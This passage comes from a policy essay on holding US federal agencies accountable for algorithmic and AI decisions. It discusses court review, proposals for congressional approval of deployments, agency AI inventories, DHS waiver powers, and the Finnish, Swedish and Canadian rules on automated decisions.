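A complex model is harder to inspect than the grid, which was printed on paper for anyone to read. Even so, Engstrom thinks the current Court would be more likely to accept such a model than to forbid it.

### Arbitrary decisions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can also set aside a decision if the agency relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important part of the problem. If the payment came from the Social Security Administration, a separate statute would apply and the court would ask whether substantial evidence supported the decision. Either way, the woman could argue that the agency never checked whose wages they were. She could win without knowing anything about the fraud model, because the missing check would be visible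 in the agency's record.

Cases that depend on what happened inside the model are harder to win. Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*. Amazon built a model to pick out promising job applicants and found that it marked down any CV containing the word "women's". An agency using a similar model could rely on sex without realising it. Salem adds that asking a model for its reasons may not help, since its explanation may not describe how it reached the result. Vendors' licensing terms also often keep the training data secret.

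Coglianese and Lai answer that an official's reasoning can't be observed directly either. Courts don't demand a complete account of human reasoning, so they will probably accept a general explanation of how a model works and what data it uses. Salem replies that courts tolerate hidden human motives because government needs people, but it doesn't need any particular model. Staff also swear an oath and have whistleblower protections, so somebody is more likely to reveal an improper reason.

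Salem's reply is a persuasive argument for stricter review, but courts have not generally been strict. Engstrom reports that most judges require little more than a reasonable relationship between an agency's model and its data. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges have also rarely reviewed an agency's choice of whom to investigate. If the second agency in the invented case had used its fraud score only to choose whom to investigate, the woman would probably have had to wait for court review until an agency acted against her.

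### The risk of fixing today's technology in law

Congress may not revisit a statute for decades, while software can change in months. A rule that made sense for one generation of systems could obstruct the next or fail to cover it. The executive can revise its instructions much sooner and doesn't need 60 votes in the Senate.

OPM's hiring advice is an example. In Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026), OPM's chief information officer said agencies had become "overly cautious" because they assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Gabe Menchaca, who worked at OMB under Biden and is now at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said agencies are so averse to risk that they often wait for OPM's permission to experiment. OPM could answer them with a memo, although it took almost 17 months. If a statute had defined "high-impact", OPM could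 still have offered its view, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges decide for themselves what a statute means.

General guidance also suits a government that uses AI for very different jobs. Friedler and Selbst mention a tool that detects invasive bullfrogs and another that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. They argue that somebody has to turn broad principles into instructions that both agencies can follow, while leaving the details to people who know the subject. That is a good reason to have a memorandum, but Congress can require one by statute, as it did in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directed OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI.

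Engstrom thinks a statute would be hard to draft in any case. If Congress regulated only advanced AI, it would miss the simple software behind many of the worst scandals, as M-25-21 already does. Regulating all automation would cover almost everything a modern government does. New York City appointed a task force to propose rules for automated decisions, and its members spent weeks debating whether Excel spreadsheets counted.

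The four proposed duties avoid part of this problem because they depend on what happens to the person, not on the type of software, so an official can answer for a decision made with a spreadsheet as well as one made with a neural network. Existing definitions have also lasted better than the speed argument implies. M-25-21 still uses a definition of AI that Congress enacted in 2018, and OMB has simply explained that it includes generative AI.

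A statute that covered every kind of software would have its own drawbacks. Engstrom warns that extra procedures can slow an already cautious government and that wealthy parties use them more readily than poor ones. Both firms and individuals could use the proposed appeal. A company disputing a large tax bill could pay lawyers to pursue every stage, while somebody who had lost a disability payment might not know where to begin. Congress could limit the duties to decisions with serious consequences, but it would then have to decide which consequences were serious enough.

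### What lawsuits leave uncorrected

Supporters of a statute reply that lawsuits are also slow, as they were in Arkansas and Michigan, and that they depend on people finding lawyers, as the people in those cases did. A claimant who wins an ordinary benefits appeal gets the payment back, but the judge does not usually inspect the software or look for other people with the same problem.

Engstrom accepts much of this criticism. He writes that individual challenges do little to fix systemic problems, and the Supreme Court has discouraged lawsuits that seek the wholesale improvement of an agency. He relies on courts mainly because he doesn't expect Congress to pass anything better. For every scandal there will be a success story, he argues, so legislators will rarely agree on broad rules. Someone who shares this political prediction could still think a statute would be an improvement.

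Judges also depend on the records agencies keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A score that an agency relied on for a decision could well be one. But some AI records are "intermediary", which agencies may destroy once they have created the next record. The guidance doesn't cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. By the time the woman sued, the agency might still have the letter stopping her payment but not the material that led to it.

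An override appeal would avoid some of these difficulties. If the woman could show that the wages belonged to somebody else, the reviewer could restore her payment that day, without having to work out why the model gave her a high score or decide whether its design was reasonable.

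## The case for approving systems before they are used

Some critics think named officials and human appeals put control at the wrong stage, because a reviewer who restores the woman's payment leaves the fraud model running. They also want binding law, but they would apply it earlier, to decide whether an agency may use a system at all. By the time anyone appeals, the agency has already bought the software, chosen the data and set the score at which payments stop.

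### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance and ten concerned American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

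Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Fourteen require human discretion. Canada's directive, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does, but none defines that term precisely.

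One of the two flaws Green finds in these policies is that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them. An agency can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a clerk who clicks "approve", and experiments suggest that even officials with real discretion are bad at telling which results to reject. A right to human review after the decision also leaves the person harmed to notice the mistake and complain.

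Oversight also makes a bad system look acceptable and moves the blame down to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work sloppy. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they had decided the police should use it.

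Green also thinks courts have been too easily reassured. In *State v. Loomis*, the judges accepted a risk score because it had not determined the sentence. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green argues that if the judges didn't trust the score, they should have barred it from court.

The four duties avoid some of this criticism. The model clauses give the named official the power to switch a system off, so an agency couldn't simply pick a clerk to take the blame. But the official may inherit software somebody else chose, and the appeal still depends on the claimant knowing that something has gone wrong.

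### Justification first, then approval

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, at least for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software was.

For anything else, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests, software can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the software helps them.

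MiDAS would have failed on both counts. Fraud depends partly on whether the claimant meant to deceive, which a mismatch in wage records can't establish. The system's wage calculations were also unreliable. A simpler program that only flagged mismatches for staff to investigate might have passed.

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also test them together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would go ahead only if the officials made better decisions with the software and could oversee it as planned. It would then keep checking for problems, such as racial disparities in how often officials overrode the software's results.

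The second stage is democratic approval. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting.

For federal agencies, Green suggests something like the notice-and-comment procedure for regulations. This is a much weaker check than the Cambridge council's power to vote a system down, because a federal agency makes the final decision itself after answering the public's comments. A court could still intervene if the agency skipped a step, as a judge did in Arkansas.

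The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly warns American states that too many leaders consider how to use AI before asking whether they should use it at all.

### Objectives, data and lost expertise

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that a person who checks results at the end controls the decision. He explains that even a capable reviewer may come too late, because other people have already built objectives and trade-offs into the system.

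In the invented case, somebody decided how many wrongly stopped payments were acceptable for each fraudster caught, and set the threshold to match. A reviewer could restore the woman's payment without learning about that choice.

Santoro also imagines a city that lets one system coordinate its services. The system sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the system sends still more police. Each decision follows from the data, so an appeal against any one of them would probably fail, and somebody would have to question the system's objective instead.

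He proposes limits on what a system may optimise, what data it may use and when it may act alone, along with rules for when staff must retrain it or switch it off. Legislatures would set the basic limits, agencies would work out the details, and suppliers would have to show that they could meet these requirements before winning a contract.

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that automation threatens the reason for giving agencies power. Congress's extensive delegation is usually explained by the fact that legislators can't master every technical subject or adapt the rules to every case, so they rely on agencies that can. Judges defer to agencies, giving weight to their judgement instead of deciding afresh, for much the same reason.

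An agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up that expertise. In the Arkansas litigation, officials admitted that they did not know how the care algorithm worked. They and their suppliers conceded in court that they had missed errors the claimants found, and often lacked the knowledge to find them. Houston's school district used a secret algorithm to score teachers and dismissed some who scored low, but never checked the system itself. A federal court found a due process violation because the teachers could not reproduce or challenge their scores.

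Coglianese argues that an algorithm's goal gives the agency the "intelligible principle" the Constitution requires. For Calo and Citron, this does not address the problem. It shows that automation can pass the courts' test for delegation, but not that the reasons for delegating still hold.

Calo and Citron's argument relied partly on courts deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which ended with *Loper Bright*. Judges still give weight to agencies' findings of fact and policy choices, but an agency that can't explain its own software has a weak claim to that weight. Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come mostly from state agencies that people sued, so these cases may be unusually bad.

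They wouldn't ban the technology, but they would have agencies adopt it only where it adds to officials' knowledge or helps them respond to people's needs. One of their examples is a North Carolina police department that used machine learning to identify officers at risk of misconduct so that managers could step in. An agency could make this case in the written justification that Green wants.

### O'Keefe's proposal for Congress

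In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would give Congress the final decision. O'Keefe shares Whitehead and Whitehead's worry about losing officials who can refuse an order. An AI system might have no conscience, reputation or fear of prosecution, and it could eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already votes on who leads a department, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should also vote on a system that could replace most of the department's staff.

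Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the areas in which abuse would be most dangerous. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. A statute would then ban AI in those areas unless Congress had expressly allowed it. The proposal is modeled on the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement without similar permission.

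Agencies would have permission from the start to develop and test systems, since otherwise they would have nothing to show Congress, and to use types of AI that seemed unlikely to threaten liberty. O'Keefe suggests that "narrow" AI, which he doesn't expect to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale, could be one such type.

For any other system, the President would send Congress a proposal that described the models and safeguards, reported the test results, and specified who could use the system, for what purposes, and which later changes were allowed. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary bill for that one deployment, which the President would have to sign unless Congress overrode a veto. The ban would still apply to every other system.

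Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. O'Keefe takes this idea from the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not provided. The penalties would give staff a personal reason to check whether a system had permission before switching it on.

Congress would also need people who could judge the proposals. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared non-partisan experts. The office would check outside test results, run some tests itself and let members try prototypes. Staff with security clearances could examine secret systems.

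In his main example, an appeal would not help. A system combines camera footage, purchased data, intelligence and old mortgage applications to find people who may have broken the law. It might find thousands of real offences, and a government could use it against its opponents while ignoring its friends. An opponent's appeal would fail if the evidence was sound, and defendants rarely manage to prove that prosecutors singled them out. So Congress would have to insist on safeguards before the system was used.

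But the proposal would probably not help the woman in the invented case. Benefits are not among O'Keefe's suggested areas, and he would allow many agencies to be entirely exempt. Even if Congress added benefits, the fraud model might count as narrow AI, and the fixed rule that flagged her wages might not count as AI at all. The systems in Michigan and Arkansas could have been excluded in the same way. O'Keefe ends by calling for consent wherever AI threatens life, liberty or property, a principle that goes well beyond his list because it would cover many benefits.

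### Congressional capacity and delay

The inventory for 2025 shows how much work Congress might take on. The Justice Department and Homeland Security reported 169 high-impact uses between them, and many are presumably in areas that O'Keefe would protect. The number of votes would depend largely on how Congress defined narrow AI. With a broad definition, Congress might consider a handful of systems a year. With a strict one, it could face dozens of technical bills when it hasn't managed to pass general rules. AI legislation "tends to stall in Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?*

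*Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes congressional committees as short of resources, with many generalists on staff. O'Keefe's research office would help with this, but it wouldn't give members a reason to agree, and O'Keefe himself doubts that more resources alone would get Congress to act. Still, he argues that Congress has made detailed decisions before, since early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations, and that automating the executive without more oversight would be worse.

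Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has also suggested that Congress authorise powerful systems before agencies use them. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he warns that a president could veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or keep systems secret. Once in force, the default ban would help with the veto problem, because the President would need a new law to deploy a system. But the President could still veto the bill that created the ban.

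The ban in O'Keefe's plan would also make agencies wait when Congress does nothing, whereas today they can carry on. Forty-one senators could keep a useful system switched off by refusing to end debate. That may be acceptable for domestic surveillance, but in a benefits agency, delay can hurt the people the law is meant to protect. If the Social Security Administration had needed a vote before using its fast-track model, some disabled people with strong claims would have waited longer for their money.

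Even a check that doesn't involve Congress can be slow. *Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers*, an essay in the Cardozo Law Review's online companion, proposes that agencies bargain with their staff's union before adopting a system. Bargaining would give employees a say, but by the essay's estimate a full dispute could last more than a year, during which the agency generally couldn't use the software.

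A vote doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Calo and Citron report that in 2011, two years before MiDAS began, Michigan's legislature let the unemployment agency seize people's money without a court order. MiDAS brought in $69 million in fines in its first year, up from $3 million the year before. Legislators who saw only those figures might have gladly approved the system. They would have needed independent tests on real cases to learn that most of the accusations were false.

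### Updates to an approved system

O'Keefe expects Congress to specify in each approval which changes an agency can make on its own. The agency could fix security flaws or improve the interface, but it would have to return to Congress before using the software for a new and riskier purpose. Congress could allow a small deployment first and expand it later, or make the permission lapse if the agency ignored a safeguard.

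It is hard to decide whether some changes to an approved system should require a new vote. A supplier may replace the underlying model with one that scores better on average but makes more mistakes about people with irregular wages. Retraining a fraud model on new data can have the same effect. Agencies would keep using outdated models if every such change needed a vote, but without any votes the system in use would soon no longer be the one Congress approved.

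An agency can also change a system's results without changing the model. Suppose Congress approved the hypothetical fraud system when it stopped payments that scored 90 or higher out of 100. The agency could later lower the threshold to 70 by editing one line in a settings file, and this could stop many more payments. An approval therefore has to cover the threshold and the data as well as the software.

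Santoro says that "episodic approvals" come too late in the decision cycle. That objection applies to a single vote before launch as well as to occasional reviews afterwards. Congress could avoid the problem by approving the limits he proposes: a maximum error rate, a list of permitted data and a rule that the system must pause if its performance drops. The agency could then update the model if each new version passed the same tests. Someone independent would have to run the tests, or the agency would be approving its own changes.

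### Low-stakes systems

Green and O'Keefe would both exempt a good deal of software. It makes no sense for Congress to vote on a program that sorts post, and Green wants a full justification only above some threshold of importance. StateScoop's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* describes a much wider rule that would require state agencies to get approval for any automated decision-making system. Agencies already used such systems to issue driving licences, award benefits and review taxes, so those systems could not have been approved before they were first used.

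A tool that seems harmless enough to exempt can still do serious damage. Federal agencies reported dozens of uses of translation tools, which might seem to qualify. Calo and Citron describe a Palestinian worker who posted "good morning" on Facebook in 2017. Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested and questioned him. A translation tool that poses little risk in a museum could therefore pose a serious one at a border post. An exemption should depend on what officials do with the output, and should end when they start using it for something more serious.

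### Combining approval with the four duties

Approval before use and the four duties mostly catch different mistakes. Tests before launch might have shown that MiDAS mishandled wages, but they couldn't have revealed that one woman's record contained somebody else's earnings, so she would still need an appeal. Equally, Congress would still have to decide whether it wanted a nationwide system for finding suspects, however many appeals succeeded.

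The named official could sign the agency's justification and answer for its accuracy. The responsible agency could submit the whole chain of systems for approval, so that legislators saw the wage database, the fraud model and the payment threshold together. Otherwise, one agency might get approval for an accurate model while another kept supplying it with bad records.

But approval could also weaken accountability. Once Congress had voted for a system, the named official could blame Congress for the results, much as Detroit's police chief blamed the investigators. Court challenges would also become harder, because a judge can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, but not an Act of Congress on that ground. The woman could still challenge how the agency handled her case, but she would struggle to argue that using the model was unreasonable. Congress would need to specify in the approving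 statute that permission to use a system is no defence when the system gets a case wrong.

Cohen and colleagues disagree with the four duties more directly. For benefits and similar decisions, they would group most appeals to look for patterns, and have experts decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. When an error turned up, the agency would automatically reopen every affected case. Claimants could speak to a trained representative, who could explain the process and flag a problem but not change the result. Reopening every affected case would help people who never appeal, which an individual override can't do. But someone living on a disability payment can't wait for a pattern to emerge. A statute could give her an immediate appeal and require the agency to include her case in its search for patterns.

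Expiry dates are easier to reconcile with approval. O'Keefe would use them for particularly risky systems, so Congress could approve one for a few years and then compare its record with the agency's promises. Each system would then need two votes, and the second would help only if legislators actually reviewed that record. Congress could limit the work by voting individually only on systems for policing, prosecution and domestic intelligence, where an appeal may come too late or miss the abuse. Benefits agencies could instead publish a justification, test the system with their own staff and answer public comments before launch, and the four duties would apply from the first day.

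## Does a statute bind agencies where a memorandum does not?

Suppose the second agency in the invented case never tested its fraud model. OMB's memorandum requires testing, so the agency has broken a rule, but the woman can't ask a court to enforce it. She can complain to the agency or write to her member of Congress. OMB can tell the agency to stop using the model, and auditors can investigate, but neither has to act.

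If Congress had put the same duty in a statute, she would have a better chance. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law", so she wouldn't need a special right to sue, provided the decision was final and had harmed her. A court can also order an agency to do what a statute requires, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions the agency is required to take.

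Because of that limit, the wording of a duty matters as much as its legal form. The memorandum provides for human review "when appropriate", and a judge could do little to enforce those words even if Congress enacted them. A duty to name the responsible official in every decision letter is much easier to enforce, since the judge only has to check the letter for a name. Congress can also exclude court review, which would leave the woman in roughly the same position as now.

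A regulation binds an agency more firmly than a memorandum but less firmly than a statute. Agencies generally have to follow their own regulations, a principle that dates from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), and they normally need a new round of public comment to repeal one. An agency could therefore give the woman enforceable rights without waiting for Congress. A later administration can replace a memorandum in a day, but it would need months or years to take away rights granted by regulation.

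### What survived the change of president

People affected by federal AI lost their rights to notice and to opt out when OMB replaced the Biden memorandum in April 2025. A similar change followed for national security systems in June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards.

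The new administration kept the federal inventory of AI uses, which Congress had already required by statute. OMB's reporting instructions cite that statute as one of the authorities for the inventory. They cite only a section of the 2025 memorandum for reports on waivers, so a future OMB could drop those reports without asking Congress.

The statute kept the inventory going but didn't make it accurate. Early versions were late, inconsistent and sometimes wrong, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The consolidated list published in 2023 had only about 700 entries. The 2024 list was better because Biden officials had improved the process, which they could do without a new law. The next list was late again. After a 43-day government shutdown, the administration moved the deadline for agencies to publish their entries from 2 December 2025 to 28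 January.

Most of the Biden memorandum's safeguards also survived without a statute, so a statute would have made the most difference to those the new administration didn't want, such as notice.

### Two high-impact uses at Health and Human Services

Agencies decide for themselves which of their systems are high-impact, and the seven minimum practices apply only to those. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* NASA labelled one of 425. The share was 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs, 36 per cent at Justice and 23 per cent at Homeland Security, while the Commerce Department left the category out of its inventory.

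Some of this variation is reasonable. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research, partly because safety standards for human spaceflight are strict. HHS labelled only two uses high-impact, which is harder to explain because OMB presumes that many medical and safety uses are. Both were still in pre-deployment, so none of its AI in operation carried the label.

In 2024, HHS had put four uses in the equivalent Biden categories. At least three were still on the 2025 list, but without the high-impact label. One is a Palantir system that helps the Office of Refugee Resettlement keep track of children whom border officers have separated from their parents. The officers send information about the parents as free text, and the system extracts the facts and flags any missing details. HHS decided the system wasn't high-impact because its output is not a "principal basis" for any decision.

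HHS may be right about how staff use the system, but an error in it could still make a child's parents harder to find. Another tool dealt with reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care. The 2024 inventory described it as recommending which reports staff should handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting facts and checking that forms are complete. If the office stopped using AI to set priorities, it had a good reason to remove the label. The inventory doesn't show whether the tool changed or only its description did.

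Agencies across the government listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventory at Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same "principal basis" reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Biden policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply when a person and a model both contribute to a decision, but it would also cover far more systems, including many that do little harm.

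OMB could adopt Friedler's test without Congress. Under a statute, the agency would no longer make the final decision about the label, because a judge could reject its reading of the definition. But a judge could do so only if somebody affected sued, and the parents of a separated child are unlikely to know that the system exists.

Internal auditors can investigate without a complaint. In July 2026, the HHS inspector general announced an audit of whether the department governs its AI as federal and departmental rules require, according to *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework* in Becker's Hospital Review. Inspectors general can publish embarrassing findings, but they can't order a department to relabel a system or switch it off.

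### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met OMB's deadline for the minimum practices and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies took the deadline seriously. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. These are the agencies' own accounts, but they suggest that a memorandum can change what agencies do even when nobody can sue to enforce it.

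Other agencies had worse records. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories.

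Other agencies avoided the requirements by deciding that some systems were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The original labels may have been too cautious, since staff can use a general office assistant for harmless work.

Formal waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one of the few in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where it waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which made the waiver unnecessary. Agencies have little reason to ask for a waiver, because it brings yearly paperwork, while removing the high-impact label takes one written explanation and ends all seven duties.

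Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, reported its safeguards in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a tool that checks travellers' identities and deleted the safeguards it had reported. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot, which could exempt it from the minimum practices, even though it had been in use since September 2025.

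The department also started using a new airport screening tool in June and marked the appeal requirement "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that an error could stop somebody from travelling or lead to their detention. The memorandum requires an appeal only "when appropriate", so the department may not have violated its terms.

More encouragingly, the same update showed that ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the memorandum led to the decision.

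Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Part of that failure concerned the AI inventory, which is required by statute. An agency can neglect a statute as well as a memorandum when nobody has both the power and a reason to enforce it, and few people could show a court that a poor inventory entry had harmed them.

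### Homeland Security's power to waive its own bans

Homeland Security's AI directive goes further than OMB's memorandum in some ways. For example, it bars staff from relying solely on AI output to arrest somebody, impose a civil penalty or deny a government benefit. A revised version took effect in September 2026. It keeps that ban but allows the department's Chief AI Officer to waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

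The officer must consult relevant colleagues, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. The clause therefore doesn't give the officer a new way to avoid OMB's seven practices. But those practices don't ban denying a benefit based solely on AI output, and one official can now allow anything that only the directive forbids.

Bowman pointed out that the waiver in Homeland Security's updated AI policy needs no independent privacy or civil-rights review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away conflicts with other policies.

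The directive also forbids improper large-scale monitoring and predictions of people's future behaviour. In September, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance. ICE said it would assess any AI the contractor used against the directive. If the AI failed, the department could change the project or waive the ban.

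Other agencies have made waivers harder to get. At OPM, a board evaluates the requests. The agency's director chairs it, and its members include the general counsel and the senior privacy official. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", as the National Law Review reports. OMB could require a similar process at every agency, but a later OMB could remove it. Congress could ban a use outright and let nobody in the executive branch waive the ban.

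### Finland's general law on automated decisions

A European agency usually needs a law to automate a decision fully. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. One exception covers automation that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. American agencies face no such general requirement, so a US statute would mostly restrict something they can already do.

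Finnish agencies had automated routine tax and social insurance decisions for years before parliament passed general rules. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) traces those rules to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee. Both saw serious problems for good administration, appeals and the liability of officials, and called for legislation.

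Liability was especially difficult because the Finnish constitution makes each official personally answerable for unlawful acts in office. A person harmed by such an act can seek damages or ask for the official's prosecution. The immigration service had proposed making only the manager of a service liable for its automated decisions, but the committee rejected this as artificial.

Parliament added chapters to two existing laws, and the additions took effect on 1 May 2023. The Administrative Procedure Act now sets out when an agency may automate a decision. The Act on Information Management in Public Administration covers how the agency must build, document and check the system.

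An agency may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made any judgement it needs. The software must follow lawful rules that people wrote in advance, so a machine-learning model must not make a fully automated decision. A program may work out from a date of birth whether an applicant is old enough for a benefit, but it must not decide whether the applicant's circumstances are exceptional.

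The written rules also help to establish liability. If people have defined every step and recorded who was responsible for it, an investigator can start from that record when a decision goes wrong. Establishing liability would be much harder with a learned model, because nobody writes its individual steps.

Before the system starts, the agency must issue a deployment decision, a formal document that gives the system's legal basis and explains how it will work. The document includes the processing rules, test reports and a risk management plan. It also describes how staff will check quality and correct errors, and how the agency has divided responsibility for the system among them. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, says it must assess and approve all of this before deployment. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, has published a deployment decision in Finnish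 and Swedish.

Agencies must tell people in the decision itself that software made it. People can ask the agency for a free review, and an official must handle the request, with some exceptions for taxes and customs. Agencies that already used automated decisions had 18 months, until November 2024, to comply.

The Finnish law covers all authorities, however important they consider a system, so an agency can't avoid it by deciding that the output is not a "principal basis". But the agency does decide which cases need individual judgement. Even a rule that looks simple can depend on an unclear phrase in the law, and whoever writes the software has to decide what that phrase means.

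Outside supervision is fairly weak. Early drafts would have let the national Information Management Board oversee an agency's decision to begin automating, but the final law omitted this power. The board can check documentation but has few powers to order changes. It had warned that it needed more time and money for its new work.

Parliament has also made an exception to its own rules. A separate law on taxes and customs, two of the areas with the most routine cases, allows software to handle some requests for review. Parliament heard 27 experts on that law and more than 60 on the general one. The tax authority needed a public vote in Parliament to get its exception, whereas Homeland Security's Chief AI Officer can grant one without telling Congress.

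### The invented case in Finland

In Finland, the paying agency couldn't let the fraud model stop the woman's payment, because the model learned its scoring from past cases. The fixed rule that flagged her wages might be acceptable, but it probably takes individual judgement to decide whose wages they were, so an official would have to decide the case.

That official could still look at the fraud score, since the law permits learned models as decision support, which it regulates much less than automated decisions. PRH's systems sometimes draft a decision, which an officer checks and completes, and the agency doesn't count this as automated decision-making. If the officer in the woman's case approved every high score without reading the file, she would get neither a notice that software had decided her case nor a published account of how it worked. A US law that copied the Finnish one would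 therefore miss much of what federal agencies do with AI.

### Sweden's single clause

Sweden shows how little a statute can contain. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, allows one official to make a decision alone, several officials to make it together, or an agency to make it automatically. Mäntylä and colleagues contrast Sweden's minor changes with the detailed restrictions in Finland, which has a similar legal tradition.

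The clause helps the agency by settling whether it may automate. It doesn't exclude learned models or cases that need judgement, and it doesn't require a deployment decision. People keep their ordinary rights to reasons and an appeal, and data protection law still applies, but the clause gives almost no basis for challenging the use of software in itself.

Congress could pass a law as short as Sweden's and say that it had regulated automated decisions. Such a law would give federal agencies a clear legal basis for their software, but it would not help the woman in the invented case.

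### Canada's directive

Canada has detailed rules for automated government decisions but no statute on the subject. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that manages the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive binds most federal departments and covers systems that make or recommend decisions, including fixed-rule software.

A department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, according to how seriously a decision could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, and how easily the government could reverse the harm. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

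Systems at higher risk levels also need more outside review and staff training, and people are entitled to fuller explanations. A system at the highest level needs the Treasury Board's approval. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

This scale avoids one weakness of the American memorandum, which applies either all seven practices or none. A US agency that thinks the full set is excessive for a records tool has a reason to remove the label. A Canadian department can assign the same tool a low level but must still publish its assessment. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it can understate the risk.

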